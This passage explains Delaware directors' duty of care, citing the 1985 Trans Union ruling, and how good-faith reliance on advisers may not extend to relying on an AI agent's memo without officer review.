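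Company directors face a similar duty. In Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, courts generally don't punish directors for a decision that turns out badly if they acted in good faith and informed themselves properly. In 1985, the state's Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had not informed themselves properly when they approved its sale after a two-hour meeting, without having studied the terms. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees, or experts chosen with reasonable care. That protection was written with human advisers in mind, so a board would be unwise to assume that it covers reliance on an AI agent. If the battery maker were a Delaware company, its directors would have a stronger defense if a named officer had reviewed the memo, could answer questions about it, and had marked the parts nobody could check.
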